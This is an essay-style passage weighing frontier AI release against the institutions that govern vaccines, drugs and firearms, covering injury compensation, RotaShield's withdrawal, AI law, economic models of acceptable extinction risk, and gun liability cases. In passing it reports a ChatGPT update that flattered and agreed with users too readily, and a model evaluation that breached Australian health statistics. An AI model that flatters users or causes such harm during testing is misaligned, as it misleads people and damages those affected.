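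By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A tax on each dose now funds a compensation programme, and injured people claim from the government without proving that anybody was at fault. In return, the Act protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. SCOTUSblog's *Vaccine manufacturers immunized from design-defect liability* (2011) quotes the relevant clause, which takes its wording almost directly from comment k. A manufacturer does not have to pay damages for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper directions and warnings.

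In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the parents of a girl who had seizures after a whooping cough vaccine argued that her injuries were avoidable because Wyeth could have used a safer design. The Supreme Court ruled against them. ABA Journal's *Vaccine Design Defect Claims in State Courts Are Pre-Empted by Federal Law* quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's reading of the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, under which side effects that remain after proper manufacture and warning count as unavoidable, even if they result from the design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented because she feared the ruling would leave nobody to make manufacturers keep improving their vaccines.

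The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) addressed this worry by considering the purposes of lawsuits over design, which are to push companies towards better designs and to compensate the injured. The majority thought the Act served both purposes by other means, because it set up the compensation programme and required federal agencies to promote safer vaccines. Sotomayor doubted that the agencies would do their part, but both sides assumed that someone had to serve these purposes in place of lawsuits. An AI developer that wants protection from lawsuits, but offers no compensation fund and accepts no regulator, is asking for the protection vaccine makers received without the measures that accompanied it.

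The programme has paid out about $5.6 billion since 1988, according to figures published in August 2026 by HRSA (2026), the US health agency that runs it. It has decided 26,670 claims and found about half of them eligible for compensation. Over 5 billion doses went out between 2006 and 2024, and 11,050 people who filed claims in those years received compensation, which is about two per million doses. (HRSA itself rounds this to one.)

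A separate programme covers vaccines and drugs used in declared emergencies, including the COVID-19 vaccines, and it has been much less generous. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) counts 14,760 claims by June 2026, of which 90 had led to payment. The programme had decided 8,004 claims and found fewer than 2% of them eligible. Some of the rejected claims were surely unfounded, but the contrast shows that a law can protect manufacturers without doing much for injured people.

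### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he became US health secretary, said in July 2025 that the main programme was broken and that he intended to fix it. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that both programmes face growing demands. In January 2026 Kennedy removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the main programme, according to a report by the news site STAT cited in *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program* by tdefender, a newsletter critical of vaccines. A bill in the House of Representatives would move some COVID-19 claims into the main programme, but Utter, an injured claimant, fears in *The Illusion of Help* that it would leave out many people whose claims have already failed.

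In October 2026 Kennedy's department announced a wider effort to document health problems after vaccination, including a new research clinic and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries (The Straits Times, *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*). Better reporting could be useful, but public health experts are alarmed about who is directing the effort. Kennedy had earlier dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and replaced them with people who often shared his views. In March 2026 a federal court blocked key parts of his changes after finding that he had broken federal law in reshaping the committee.

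A committee's approval is useful evidence only if its members judge by the data and could have said no. The vaccine committee shows that a politician can capture such a committee, whereas people who want a similar one for AI usually worry about capture by the companies.

### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and in the 1980s experts estimated that it killed 873,000 children a year, nearly all of them in poor countries. RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, was licensed in the United States in August 1998. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that 600,000 children received the vaccine within nine months. Some of them then developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which part of the bowel folds into itself.

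The trials had shown a weak sign of this. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports five cases among 10,054 infants who received RotaShield or a similar vaccine, and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. The rates were 5.0 and 2.2 per 10,000, but one more case in the placebo group would have nearly closed the gap. The difference was not statistically significant, and investigators found no sign that the vaccine was responsible, but the manufacturer still listed the obstruction as a possible side effect.

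In July 1999, CDC told doctors to postpone using RotaShield after 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants (CDC, *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*). Two large investigations then found that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants. For 600,000 children, that is 60 to 120 extra cases, and almost all patients recover with prompt treatment. In October the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

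RotaShield's benefit in the United States was modest because doctors believed they could prevent most severe rotavirus complications by giving children fluids. CDC gives this as one reason for the decision. The committee compared RotaShield with the treatment children would otherwise have had, rather than with no treatment. Later rotavirus vaccines have stayed in use although some studies link them to one to six extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*.

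Schwartz (2012) notes in *The First Rotavirus Vaccine and the Politics of Acceptable Risk* that defenders of American vaccine policy often cite RotaShield as proof that safety monitoring works. The monitoring did work, and it was necessary because the trials were too small to establish whether the vaccine was safe.

### Seven conditions

These cases suggest seven conditions under which a company may sell a product that it knows will hurt some people:

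- The people exposed to the risk can expect to benefit, compared with the best alternative they have.
- The company tests the product in stages, on a few people before many.
- An independent body examines the evidence and can refuse permission.
- The people exposed, or their parents, know about the risk and can decline it.
- Somebody watches for harm after the sale.
- Injured people receive compensation without having to prove fault.
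- The company or the government can withdraw the product.

Medicine doesn't always meet all seven conditions. Vaccine mandates restrict the freedom to decline, and the children who caught polio at home from a vaccinated brother had no choice. The Pasteur treatment came into use long before modern regulators existed. But a company that meets most of the conditions has a much better claim to be acting permissibly than one that can cite only its product's benefits.

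### Benefit and consent for AI

Frontier AI models have real benefits. People use them to write software, learn languages and understand medical results, and people who never use them may one day take a drug that AI helped to discover. The largest benefits that developers mention, such as curing most diseases, are forecasts. US law has required drug companies since 1962 to prove that a drug works before selling it, but no law requires an AI developer to prove that a new model is beneficial.

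The comparison with the best alternative, which counted against RotaShield, also matters for frontier AI. A developer that wants to release a more dangerous model should compare it with the models people already have and with specialised tools that can't do much damage. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins and has helped many biologists, but it can't break into a hospital's computers. If a narrow tool could deliver most of the medical benefit, that benefit is a weak reason to accept the dangers of a general agent.

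AI developers do worst on consent. Unlike parents who could refuse RotaShield for their children, people cannot opt out of living in a world with frontier models. The closest substitute for individual consent is a well-informed decision by an elected government. This is one reason independent approval matters more for AI than for a medicine that an adult chooses to take.

### Testing and approval

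Drug companies run their own trials, so it isn't damning that AI developers run many of their own tests. The two industries differ in who can stop a company. In the United States, a drug company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before first testing a new drug on people, and the agency can block the trial. The FDA later reviews the detailed results and can keep the drug off the market.

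The main laws on frontier AI require much less. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026.

| | New drugs in the US | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before early tests | FDA can block trials on people | Developer notifies the European Commission of very large models | Nothing comparable |
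| Before release | FDA must approve the drug | Developer must evaluate the model and reduce serious risks | Developer must publish its risk assessment by the day of release |
| After serious incidents | Report within 15 days if the side effect is unexpected | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Power to withdraw | FDA can revoke approval | Commission can order a recall | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, but no recall |

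California's reporting deadline matches the FDA's, but neither AI law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The rules on outside audits are also weak. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. A European code of practice generally expects signatories to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

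Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. In 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But because the institutes depend on the developers' invitation, they can't refuse approval and have reason to worry about not being invited back.

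Even with an independent regulator, tests can easily miss rare failures, as RotaShield showed. Suppose a developer makes n independent attempts to get a dangerous answer out of a model, and all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate p consistent with this result satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be three in 10,000. If the model handles a billion requests a day, and real requests resemble the tests, that would allow 300,000 failures a day. The makers of the next rotavirus vaccines dealt with a similar problem by running trials on more than 60,000 infants, but an AI developer can't solve it just by running more tests, because attackers look for requests that the testers never tried.

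Tests of AI models can be dangerous too. The breach of Australian health statistics happened during an evaluation of an unreleased model. Volunteers in a drug trial sign a consent form, but the Australian government didn't know it was part of an experiment. Drug law regulates trials as well as sales, whereas AI rules that apply only at release would not cover this kind of accident.

### Monitoring, compensation and withdrawal

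AI developers can monitor their products better than vaccine manufacturers can, at least when the model runs on the company's own computers. They can search millions of conversations for signs of misuse. But outsiders usually have to wait for the company to tell them what it found, as Australia had to. Anyone can report a suspected vaccine injury to the American database, and in 1999 the CDC itself investigated the reports instead of waiting for the manufacturer.

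Developers can also withdraw an AI model more quickly than a vaccine. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company later admitted that some of its testers had felt it was slightly off, but it had gone ahead because other results looked good. OpenAI began to remove the update within three days, whereas RotaShield had been available for nine months when CDC told doctors to postpone using it.

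This advantage disappears when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model and can often remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall those copies, and the developer can't see what people do with them. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before it publishes weights.

No fund compensates people injured by frontier AI. They can sue, but they would have to show which model was involved and often that the developer was at fault. A tax on the largest developers could fund a compensation programme like the one for vaccines, though the programme would be useful only after accidents that leave people to compensate and a government that still functions.

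### The cost of delay

Critics of drug regulation argue that it kills people by keeping good medicines from them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter American law of 1962 had more than halved the number of new drugs without noticeably improving their quality. Regulators also have a motive to be too slow, because patients injured by an approved drug can complain publicly, while those who die waiting for a drug usually never know that it could have saved them. If advanced AI could prevent even 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, delaying it by a year would result in about 600,000 more deaths.

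RotaShield supports this objection. When *Assessment of risk of intussusception* appeared, rotavirus caused 215,000 deaths a year worldwide. About 20% of them, or some 43,000, were young children in India. India had around 25 million births a year, so the disease killed about 17 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have saved eight or nine lives for every one or two bowel obstructions it caused. Withdrawing RotaShield in America was sensible for infants there, but it ended the vaccine's prospects everywhere and probably led to many deaths in other countries during the seven years before replacements were available.

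The delay objection is serious, but it doesn't show that companies should decide for themselves. The mistake over RotaShield was to apply a judgment about American children to Indian children, and a regulator that considered both could have avoided it. Regulators can also move fast. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and by December British and American regulators had authorised vaccines after trials on tens of thousands of people.

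Haste can also cause delay. The US had to interrupt its polio vaccination programme in 1955 because of the Cutter incident, and if Offit is right, the lawsuits that followed discouraged companies from making vaccines for decades. A large AI accident might similarly lead frightened governments to ban useful systems along with dangerous ones. The lives that AI might save are a reason to hurry with the systems that would save them. A regulator could take weeks to clear a program that reads cancer scans and still spend a year reviewing an agent that can write its own software and operate other people's computers.

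A drug-style approval system would also be hard to apply to AI in practice. The FDA decides whether a particular drug treats a particular disease, and it has decades of experience doing so. A frontier model has no single use, and nobody has tests that can establish that it is safe. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to ban every new model, but if it accepted whatever tests the companies had, its approval would mean little. It could start by approving models only for limited uses and extend the approval as evidence accumulated.

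### Whether benefit is enough

Benefit alone can sometimes excuse a dangerous product. A doctor in a remote village might have an untested rabies vaccine and a patient who is certain to die without it. If the patient understands the danger and wants the injection, the doctor can rightly give it without a committee's permission, because the patient receives the benefit, has no better option and has agreed.

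A company that sells to millions of healthy people can't rely on this excuse. Its customers can't check its claims, and it gains from exaggerating them. Some of the people it harms will never have agreed to the risk. Trials, regulators, monitoring and compensation partly make up for these problems, but they can't make up for a lack of benefit. For example, the FDA has regulated cigarettes since 2009, but this hasn't made selling them respectable.

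Frontier AI is closer to the mass-market vaccine than to the village doctor, and its risk reaches further because it also falls on people who never use the product. Its benefits make the case against developers weaker than the case against tobacco companies, but they aren't a full defence while AI lacks most of the institutions that medicines and vaccines have. Only governments can create a regulator, but developers can already accept evaluators they didn't choose, set aside money for victims and hold back a model until outsiders have finished testing it. They can also stop resisting the laws that would create these institutions, or at least say which version they would accept. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual independent audits and the ability to shut a model down.

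## How much catastrophic risk large benefits could justify

Even if AI developers had regulators, staged trials and a compensation fund like those for vaccines, they would still have to explain why the benefits of AI are worth a chance of human extinction. A few economists have tried to calculate how large a chance could be worth taking, and their answers range from over 90% to less than one in 80,000. The answers depend mainly on how much people would gain from becoming extremely rich and whether AI would also help them live longer. This kind of calculation doesn't apply to cigarettes, because smoking didn't make customers rich or help them live longer.

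### Trading extinction for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should keep using a hypothetical AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Growth in the United States has been about 2% a year over the past 150 years. Another year of use brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything, so the AI is worth using until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). Jones values a year of an average American's life today at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money.

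In Jones's model, the acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. At 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. At 2, each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk for a 57% rise in consumption. If the AI were twice as dangerous, society should never switch it on in either case. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", so these results show how the answer depends on the assumptions and aren't estimates of how dangerous AI is.

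The following calculation is simpler than Jones's and doesn't come from his paper, but it shows why risk aversion matters so much. Utility is a measure of how good life is for a person. Let it be 0 if humanity goes extinct and 6 today. Set today's consumption at 1, and let a tiny increase from that level add an equal amount of utility (a marginal utility of 1). If AI would make everybody 55 times as rich, the largest acceptable chance of extinction, d, solves this equation:

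(1 − d) × future utility = 6

| Relative risk aversion | Utility at consumption c | Utility at 55 times today's consumption | Acceptable risk d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 10.01 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6.98 | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.50 | 8% |

(The 40% is higher than Jones's 33% because it is the risk at which the whole gamble stops being worthwhile, while his society stops as soon as one more year isn't worth it.)

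With a risk aversion of 2, utility can approach 7 but never reach it, however rich people become. They already have 6, so even infinite wealth couldn't justify a risk above one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so if AI could make people infinitely rich, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Jones finds this result unappealing. Most empirical estimates of risk aversion are also above 1, so the lower figures in the table are more believable.

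Jones's second model makes the risk a single event and takes account of the growth people would have without AI. Someone who turns AI down still gets richer at 2% a year, which makes the gamble less attractive. These are the largest risks he thinks society should accept:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
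| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which is well above the risk that wealth alone could justify at a risk aversion of 2 or 3. A developer whose own staff believe such a figure has to promise much longer lives, as well as prosperity, to defend taking the risk.

### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far lower figures. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They imagine an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy and raises growth to 30% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% yearly discount on the future, society should accept a one-off extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. The limit is 45% with logarithmic utility and about one in 87,000 with a risk aversion of 2. If the danger keeps growing along with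 consumption, they find that at a risk aversion of 1.5 society should never build the AI.

Part of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's estimate and Jones's comes from the level of consumption at which they set utility to zero. Growiec and Prettner set it to zero for a person living at the bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so AI can add almost nothing. The same assumptions make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. Hardly anyone behaves as if a year of life were worth that much, so 0.28% is probably too low an estimate of the risk people would take to become richer.

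Jones's figures may also be too generous because economists mostly infer the value of a life from how people treat small risks, such as the extra pay they want for a slightly more dangerous job. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death wouldn't necessarily accept $2.5 million for a one-in-four chance.

### Longer lives

Longer lives change the result because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. Suppose AI doubled everyone's remaining years without making anybody richer. In the simple calculation above, future utility would be 12 instead of 6, and a 50% chance of extinction would be acceptable. Jones's figures for halving the death rate are lower, between 26% and 29% at a risk aversion of 2 or 3, because he gives less weight to later years.

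Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his case entirely on longer lives. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people can stay safe by not playing, whereas everyone alive today will die without better medicine. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

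Part of this argument holds even if such medicine is very unlikely. If a safe superintelligence had only a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise added nothing, the break-even risk would still be about 25%. But this result is also a reason to distrust the method, because few people would accept a one-in-four chance of dying this year for a 1% chance of living more than a thousand years, and it isn't obvious that refusing would be a mistake.

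The surgery comparison also makes the gamble look more acceptable than it is, because unlike the heart patient or someone with rabies, most people aren't close to death and can't refuse. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who operates on everyone in a town, including the children, while they sleep.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive now. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he cautioned that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other factors too. By contrast, his earlier *Astronomical Waste* considered the enormous number of people who could live in the future. It concluded that utilitarians should make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay would prevent only some of them.

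Jones finds the same effect when AI brings only wealth. As he gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, even if the reward is infinite consumption. But when AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because future generations would live longer too, and there could be many of them.

That second result assumes that a society without this AI would never halve its death rate, which is hard to believe over such a long period. If ordinary medicine could do it in 300 years, rejecting the AI would delay longer lives by three centuries, whereas extinction would prevent all future lives. Counting future generations would then again be a strong argument for caution.

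### What waiting would cost

The same weakness affects the calculations for people alive today. Jones mostly compares AI now with no AI, though he acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. If society could safely have the same longer lives in ten years, the largest risk worth taking to have them immediately would fall from 25% to about 4.5%, using Jones's discount rate and death rates and ignoring any gain in wealth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, and after correcting an error in 2025 he found that pausing was best under some assumptions.

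Bostrom compares different launch dates, weighing further safety research against the 170,000 people who die every day (62 million a year). In his model the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it gets longer if the initial danger is very high and safety research is slow. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The 97% figure is the level of risk at which launching immediately would be no better than never launching, so it isn't his advice about when to launch.

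A developer in a hurry would have to show that waiting would lose more lives than it saved. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% today and another year of safety research would cut it to 18%. Waiting would save 160 million lives on average, which is 2% of 8 billion. But some people would die during that year whom a successful launch would have saved. About 62 million people die each year, so even if AI could prevent every death from the day of its launch, an 80% chance of success would save about 50 million of them on average. Waiting would therefore save about three times as many lives as it lost.

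Bostrom's model may make haste look better than this, because he assumes everyone has the same constant chance of dying each year. If that chance matches his 40-year life expectancy, it is 2.5%, or 200 million deaths a year, about three times the number he cites. At that rate, waiting in the example would lead to 160 million deaths and gain nothing.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Spending more on safety could also reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and has a 1% chance of causing extinction over ten years. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter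 of it. Even so, the best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the danger was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. All of these figures leave out future generations. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion, while Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has certainly risen since then, and nobody knows how much each extra billion would reduce the risk. But the benefits of AI can justify only the danger that remains after affordable precautions, just as the legal exception for vaccines covers only unavoidable harm.

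### Who gains and who decides

All of these models add up the gains and losses of different people, or treat everyone as the same average person. Suppose a hundred people consume equal amounts, and AI raises their total consumption 55-fold, but one of them gets the whole increase. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk based on their average utility is 1.4%, compared with 40% if they shared the increase equally. That average combines one person who would accept a 59% chance of extinction with 99 who should accept none. Jones notes that poor people should be willing to take bigger risks for growth than rich people because they need the money more, but this holds only if the growth reaches them.

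How much risk a longer life could justify also depends on a person's age. If AI gave everyone another 20 years, a person with ten years left would break even in expected years of life at a 67% risk of extinction, and a child with 70 years left at 22%, but a developer can't expose them to different risks.

Some philosophers object to adding up benefits across people at all. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer's disappointment is anywhere near as bad as his pain. On this view, a slightly richer life for billions of people can't make up for killing some of them.

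The objection is much weaker when AI would save lives, because a patient who needs a cure has as serious a complaint as someone whom AI might kill. But saving as many people as AI kills may not be enough to justify the risk. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five patients with his organs. Similarly, the developer would be responsible for the deaths its own system caused, whereas disease would kill the patients who could have been saved if AI had not been delayed.

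Consent could answer part of this objection. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and thinks developers should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before building superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's odds. But a majority can't consent for those who vote no, and a dying patient could complain that healthy voters who chose to wait were choosing his death. A vote would still be fairer than leaving the choice to a company's board, since the board would be choosing for both the patient and the voters.

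The people likely to decide whether to deploy AGI have unusual reasons to gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or chief executives to make the decision, and think their careers suggest that they have exceptionally little fear of such risks. Competition may also push them to go ahead.

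A company that did the calculation itself could choose the answer by choosing the assumptions. In Growiec and Prettner's model, raising risk aversion from 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable risk from 45% to 0.28%, and no experiment can establish how averse humanity ought to be to its own extinction. A developer that wanted to go ahead at a 20% risk could assume a risk aversion of 1. Critics could call that assumption implausible but couldn't prove it wrong, so somebody who doesn't own shares in the company should choose the value.

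## Products dangerous because they work: firearms, explosives and AI capability

Some products are dangerous because of the feature customers buy them for, so affordable precautions can remove only part of the danger. A police officer needs a gun that can kill, and a quarry needs dynamite that explodes. An AI model that finds security flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. American courts have often decided what the makers of such products owe the people who get hurt, and they have usually sided with the makers. The courts' reasons apply less strongly to AI developers than to gun makers, because a developer can keep control of its product after selling it.

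### Fuel tanks and guns

Strict product liability requires a defect, and courts mostly use two tests to decide whether a design has one. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk/utility test, it is defective if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Plaintiffs often try to meet the second test by describing a safer design that would have been just as useful. This works well for a fuel tank like the Ford Pinto's, because the tank's tendency to burst adds nothing to the car's usefulness.

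The test of whether a product is defective works badly for a gun. Olen Kelley was working in a Maryland grocery store when a robber shot him in the chest, and he sued the German company that had designed the revolver. Judge Eldridge (1985), in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.*, compared the gun to a car. A driver can run down a pedestrian in a sound car, because cars are heavy and fast. The car is defective only if something is wrong with it, such as a fuel tank that easily explodes in a rear-end collision. A gun would be defective if a weak part made it fire unexpectedly, but Kelley's attacker had pulled the trigger and the gun had worked.

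The court also refused to weigh the gun's risks against its benefits. Eldridge thought the risk/utility test applied only to products that go wrong, and he cited cases about a machine that tipped over, a motor home that exploded and a power press that caught a worker's hands.

The consumer-expectation test is a sensible account of what "defective" means, but a poor moral excuse. If a company has to answer only for dangers that surprise the buyer, it can sell any product, however deadly, as long as the danger is well known. The test also ignores the expectations of victims who, like Kelley, had not bought the gun.

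A later Maryland case shows that courts can accept this excuse even when the company could have made its product safer. In *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Company, Inc* (Davis, 2001), a mother sued a gun maker because her three-year-old son had shot himself with its pistol. She argued that the company should have made the gun harder for a child to fire. The court ruled for the company over the dissent of two judges, and Maryland's highest court agreed in 2002, because the pistol had done what a buyer would expect. But a child-resistant lock would have left the gun useful to an adult. A company can fairly call a danger necessary only if removing it would also remove the product's benefit.

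### Guns that were mostly useful for crime

Eldridge made an exception for the short-barrelled pistols known as Saturday Night Specials. Maryland allowed people to use handguns for policing, sport and the protection of homes and shops. Saturday Night Specials were too inaccurate and unreliable for any of these uses, but criminals liked them because they were cheap and easy to hide. Eldridge cited a magazine report that a salesman for R.G. Industries had recommended one of its guns to shops near a "ghetto area" and said he would be afraid to fire another of them. The court concluded that the makers knew, or ought to have known, that people would use Saturday Night Specials mainly for crime. It held makers and sellers strictly liable to innocent people whom criminals shot with these guns, even though the guns weren't defective.

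The ruling lasted three years, until Maryland's legislature passed an Act in 1988 that abolished this liability and set up a board to decide which handguns companies could sell. Voters approved the Act in a referendum that November, and the Maryland State Administrative Board of Election Laws certified its text. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that activists on both sides thought it gave Maryland the strictest handgun sales laws in the country. The Act protected gun makers from the lawsuits but barred them from selling the guns that Eldridge condemned.

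Most people use a general-purpose AI model for ordinary work, so it isn't like a Saturday Night Special. A program advertised for making fake nude pictures of classmates is much closer. But judging a frontier model as a single product overlooks a difference between its abilities. Very many people have a good reason to want help writing software, while very few have a good reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily. An AI developer can sometimes withhold one ability from most users and leave the others available, whereas a pistol maker can't remove the gun's power to murder and keep its power to defend.

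### Sandy Hook and the limits of immunity

Many American cities and victims sued gun makers in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes others commit with their products. The most relevant exception applies when a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and thereby caused the harm.

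Families of the victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting tested that exception. In December 2012 Adam Lanza killed 20 children and six staff members with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. The families of nine of the dead sued Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand, and the companies that had distributed and sold the rifle. *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (Palmer, 2019) rejected their broadest argument, that merely selling such rifles to civilians made the companies responsible for crimes committed with them.

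Palmer also rejected a claim of negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person the supplier has reason to think is unfit to have it. The rule goes back to an English case of 1816, in which a man sent a young girl to fetch a loaded gun. The claim depends on what the supplier knows about the next person in the chain. Remington had sold the rifle to a distributor, the distributor to a shop, and the shop to Lanza's mother, and the families didn't allege that any of these sellers had a specific reason to distrust the next buyer.

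One claim survived, by four votes to three, according to Day Pitney's *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019). The families alleged that Remington had advertised the rifle for attacks that no civilian could legally carry out. Its advertisements called the gun "the ultimate combat weapons system", and one read "Forces of opposition, bow down." The majority held that Connecticut could apply its law against unfair trade practices to such advertising. The dissenting justices in the Supreme Court of Connecticut (2019) argued that the exception covered only laws specifically about guns. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes that the US Supreme Court has still not settled which laws count.

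The case settled before trial. Four insurers agreed to pay the full $73 million because Remington was bankrupt, and the families won the right to publish documents about its marketing (Collins, 2022, *Sandy Hook families settle for $73 million with gun maker Remington*). Remington had maintained that there was no evidence its advertising had influenced Lanza, and the settlement doesn't disprove that. But the case established that a company can be at fault for whom it markets a product to, even when selling that product is lawful.

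### Knowing that some customers are criminals

Mexico has only one gun store, but its drug cartels have many American guns. In 2021 the Mexican government sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, refused to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed guns to appeal to the cartels. One Colt pistol carried a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. To get around the 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, Mexico had to show that the companies had aided and abetted the dealers' crimes.

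In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Justice Elena Kagan (2025) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that gun manufacturers aided and abetted illegal gun sales. An accomplice must take an active step to help a crime and must want it to succeed. A merchant who knows that some customers will misuse her goods doesn't become their accomplice by selling to everyone on the same terms, and she usually doesn't become one by merely failing to stop them.

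Kagan illustrated the rule with two earlier cases. In 1943, the Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that had supplied a small-town doctor with 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times the amount an average doctor needed. The pharmacy gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. In 2023, the Court dismissed a suit against Twitter and other social media companies over an ISIS attack. The companies knew that ISIS supporters used their services but had given them no special treatment.

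The gun manufacturers' conduct looked more like Twitter's than the pharmacy's. They sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not named any dealer that the manufacturers knew was breaking the law.

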